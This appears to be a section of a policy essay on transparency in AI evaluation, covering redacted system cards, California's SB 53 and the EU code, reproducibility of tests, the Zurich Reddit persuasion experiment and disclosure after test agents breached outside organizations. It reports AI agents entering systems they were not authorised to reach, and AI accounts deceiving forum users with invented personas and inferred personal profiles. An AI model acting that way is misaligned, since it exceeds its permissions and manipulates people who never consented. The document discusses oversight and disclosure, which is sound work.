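Outside checks can also come late. A September 2026 system card from Anthropic relies on an August risk report whose public file has "Redacted" in its title. METR published its reviews of two sections on October 20 and November 5. Anthropic had also asked one of its own models whether the draft omitted or over-redacted anything, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The model had access to internal messages, documents and code. Its review took 24 minutes and opened with a statement that it had a conflict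 of interest. Such a review might catch a careless omission, but it cannot replace an outside one, because Anthropic built the model and chose what it could search.

Evaluators' reports have redactions too. Lucas Sato of METR listed material missing from a public METR report, including longer extracts from a model's reasoning and some context about an interim version that METR had shared with OpenAI. He wrote that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone.

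### What California and the EU let developers withhold

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of a California law that requires large developers of the most powerful AI models to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

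| | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer publishes | Summaries of its risk assessments and their results | Summaries of its risk results and safeguards, where the public needs them to assess or reduce serious risks |
| What it may withhold | Whatever it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information |
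| Must it explain a redaction? | Yes, as far as the reason for the redaction allows | Not specified |
| Who holds the full text? | The developer, for five years | The developer and the EU's AI Office |

Neither document lists reputation as a reason to withhold information, but a developer could call an embarrassing test result a trade secret or commercially sensitive.

In California, no outsider routinely compares the public text with the unredacted text. The state's Attorney General can sue a developer that violates SB 53 and could seek the unredacted text, but would first need a reason to suspect a violation. An employee might supply that reason, and the law protects some employees who do. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could cover a report that claims a low risk and redacts the evidence against that claim.

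The EU's AI Office is better placed to check whether a company removed a dangerous method or just a bad score. Developers that sign the code give the office their reports on each model without redactions, unless national-security law requires some. However, the office has to protect confidential information, and the code has no procedure for the public to challenge a redaction. Meta refused to sign the code, so it has not promised to share its reports this way.

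A larger gap in both sets of rules is that they require only summaries. SB 53 makes a developer justify a redaction, but a developer can leave information out by writing a shorter summary, without giving a reason.

California could make later checks more reliable by requiring developers to publish a cryptographic hash of the full text. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. If the Attorney General obtained the full text four years later, they could use the hash to check whether the developer had altered it, but not whether the redactions had been justified.

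### Results that outsiders can't reproduce

To repeat a test, a scientist needs the questions, the method and the same model. Evaluators may keep the questions private or redact the method, and a company can replace the model at any time. Zhu and colleagues warn that commercial chatbots may change even when their names stay the same. Even with the original requests, a second team could therefore get different results from BioDisclose and not know whether the first team had made a mistake.

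*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* recommends letting outside evaluators keep using a model after its developer has replaced it. They could then repeat tests, which would make it harder for developers to report only their best runs. The EU code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, which left little time to repeat tests.

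Outsiders can still examine the system cards that developers publish. The Norwegian research institute Simula has compared those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to see how transparent and verifiable they are, according to its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Such a comparison can reveal that a developer never described its method, but not that a hidden answer was graded wrongly.

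A trusted reviewer could find many such errors without seeing the whole test. If one grade in ten were wrong, a reviewer who regraded 30 randomly chosen answers would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 minus 0.9 to the power of 30). The evaluator could publish the reviewer's name and the number of errors while keeping the answers private. This check would be much better than asking readers to trust the score, but it wouldn't replace a full repetition because it would miss a fault in the design of the questions.

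### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Sometimes the people affected by a test are its unwitting participants rather than readers of the report. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on Reddit's r/changemyview, a forum with about 3.8 million members who post opinions and invite others to change their minds. They wanted to know how persuasive AI could be in real discussions. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and some posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers used a second model to guess the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

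The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Its users did not know about the experiment, so they could not refuse or withdraw. The researchers nevertheless told the model that the users had given informed consent.

The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment, and the moderators told the users on April 26, 2025. According to a draft of the paper, 18% of the personalized comments changed the original poster's mind, compared with 17% of AI comments without personal information and about 3% of human comments. If those figures are right, guessing at people's private characteristics made the AI comments barely more persuasive.

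The moderators asked the university to block publication. They argued that publishing would encourage other researchers to experiment on people without consent. They also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with posts from the same forum without putting any AI comments on it. The researchers replied that the subject was important, that telling users about the test would have spoiled it, and that a person had checked every comment before it went up.

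The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The moderators said the university also told them that the risks were minimal and that suppressing such important findings would be disproportionate. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish.

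The moderators objected to how the researchers had obtained the results, whereas the usual argument for withholding concerns what readers might do with them. The moderators' point about incentives is persuasive, since publishing the paper would have rewarded the researchers for breaking the rules. The best argument for publishing is that suppressing the paper would not undo the harm already done to the users. OpenAI's method also can't measure how people respond when they believe they are talking to another person.

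The decision not to publish came too late to keep the results private. News reports had already spread the main figures from the draft, so the public knew them but other scientists had no full paper to examine. A journal handled a similar dispute differently in 2014, after Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 690,000 users to study their emotions. The journal left the paper in print and attached an editorial expression of concern about consent.

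### When to tell outsiders, and whether to name them

In 2026, AI agents that developers were testing reached the computer systems of outside organizations that had not agreed to take part in the tests. This raises the questions of when a developer should tell these organizations and whether its report should name them.

A developer should tell an organization as soon as it has good reason to think its agent got into the organization's systems, even if it doesn't yet know exactly what happened. The organization may need to change passwords, preserve its records and find out whether anyone else's data is at risk. A short warning on the first day is more useful for this than a complete report a month later. The justification for secrecy in Zurich doesn't apply here, because by then there is no experiment to protect.

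SB 53 does little to guarantee such a warning. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a break-in that hurts nobody and causes limited damage would often fall outside the definition. Even when a developer reports an incident, the affected organization couldn't count on learning about it from the state, because the reports are exempt from California's public-records law and the office's annual summary, due from January 2027, will be anonymized.

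Publication can wait until the affected organization has secured its systems. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the finder sets the deadline. That would be unfair here because the finder is the developer, which caused the intrusion and has its own reputation to protect. The affected organization should have more say over the timing, but neither side should be able to delay indefinitely if other organizations have the same weakness.

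Naming an organization that an AI agent attacked can drive away its customers and attract other attackers, so the developer should normally ask its permission first. Calling it "a software company" is often enough for readers to understand what the agent did. The organization's wishes should matter less if its customers need the name to protect themselves, for example because the agent reached their data. The developer should always name itself, since otherwise nobody could hold it responsible.

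Individuals have a stronger claim to anonymity than companies do, and removing their usernames may not be enough, because anyone who pastes a quoted Reddit comment into a search engine may find the person who wrote it. Evaluators who study online conversations should therefore publish totals or reworded examples instead of quotations, and inform the people involved directly where they can.
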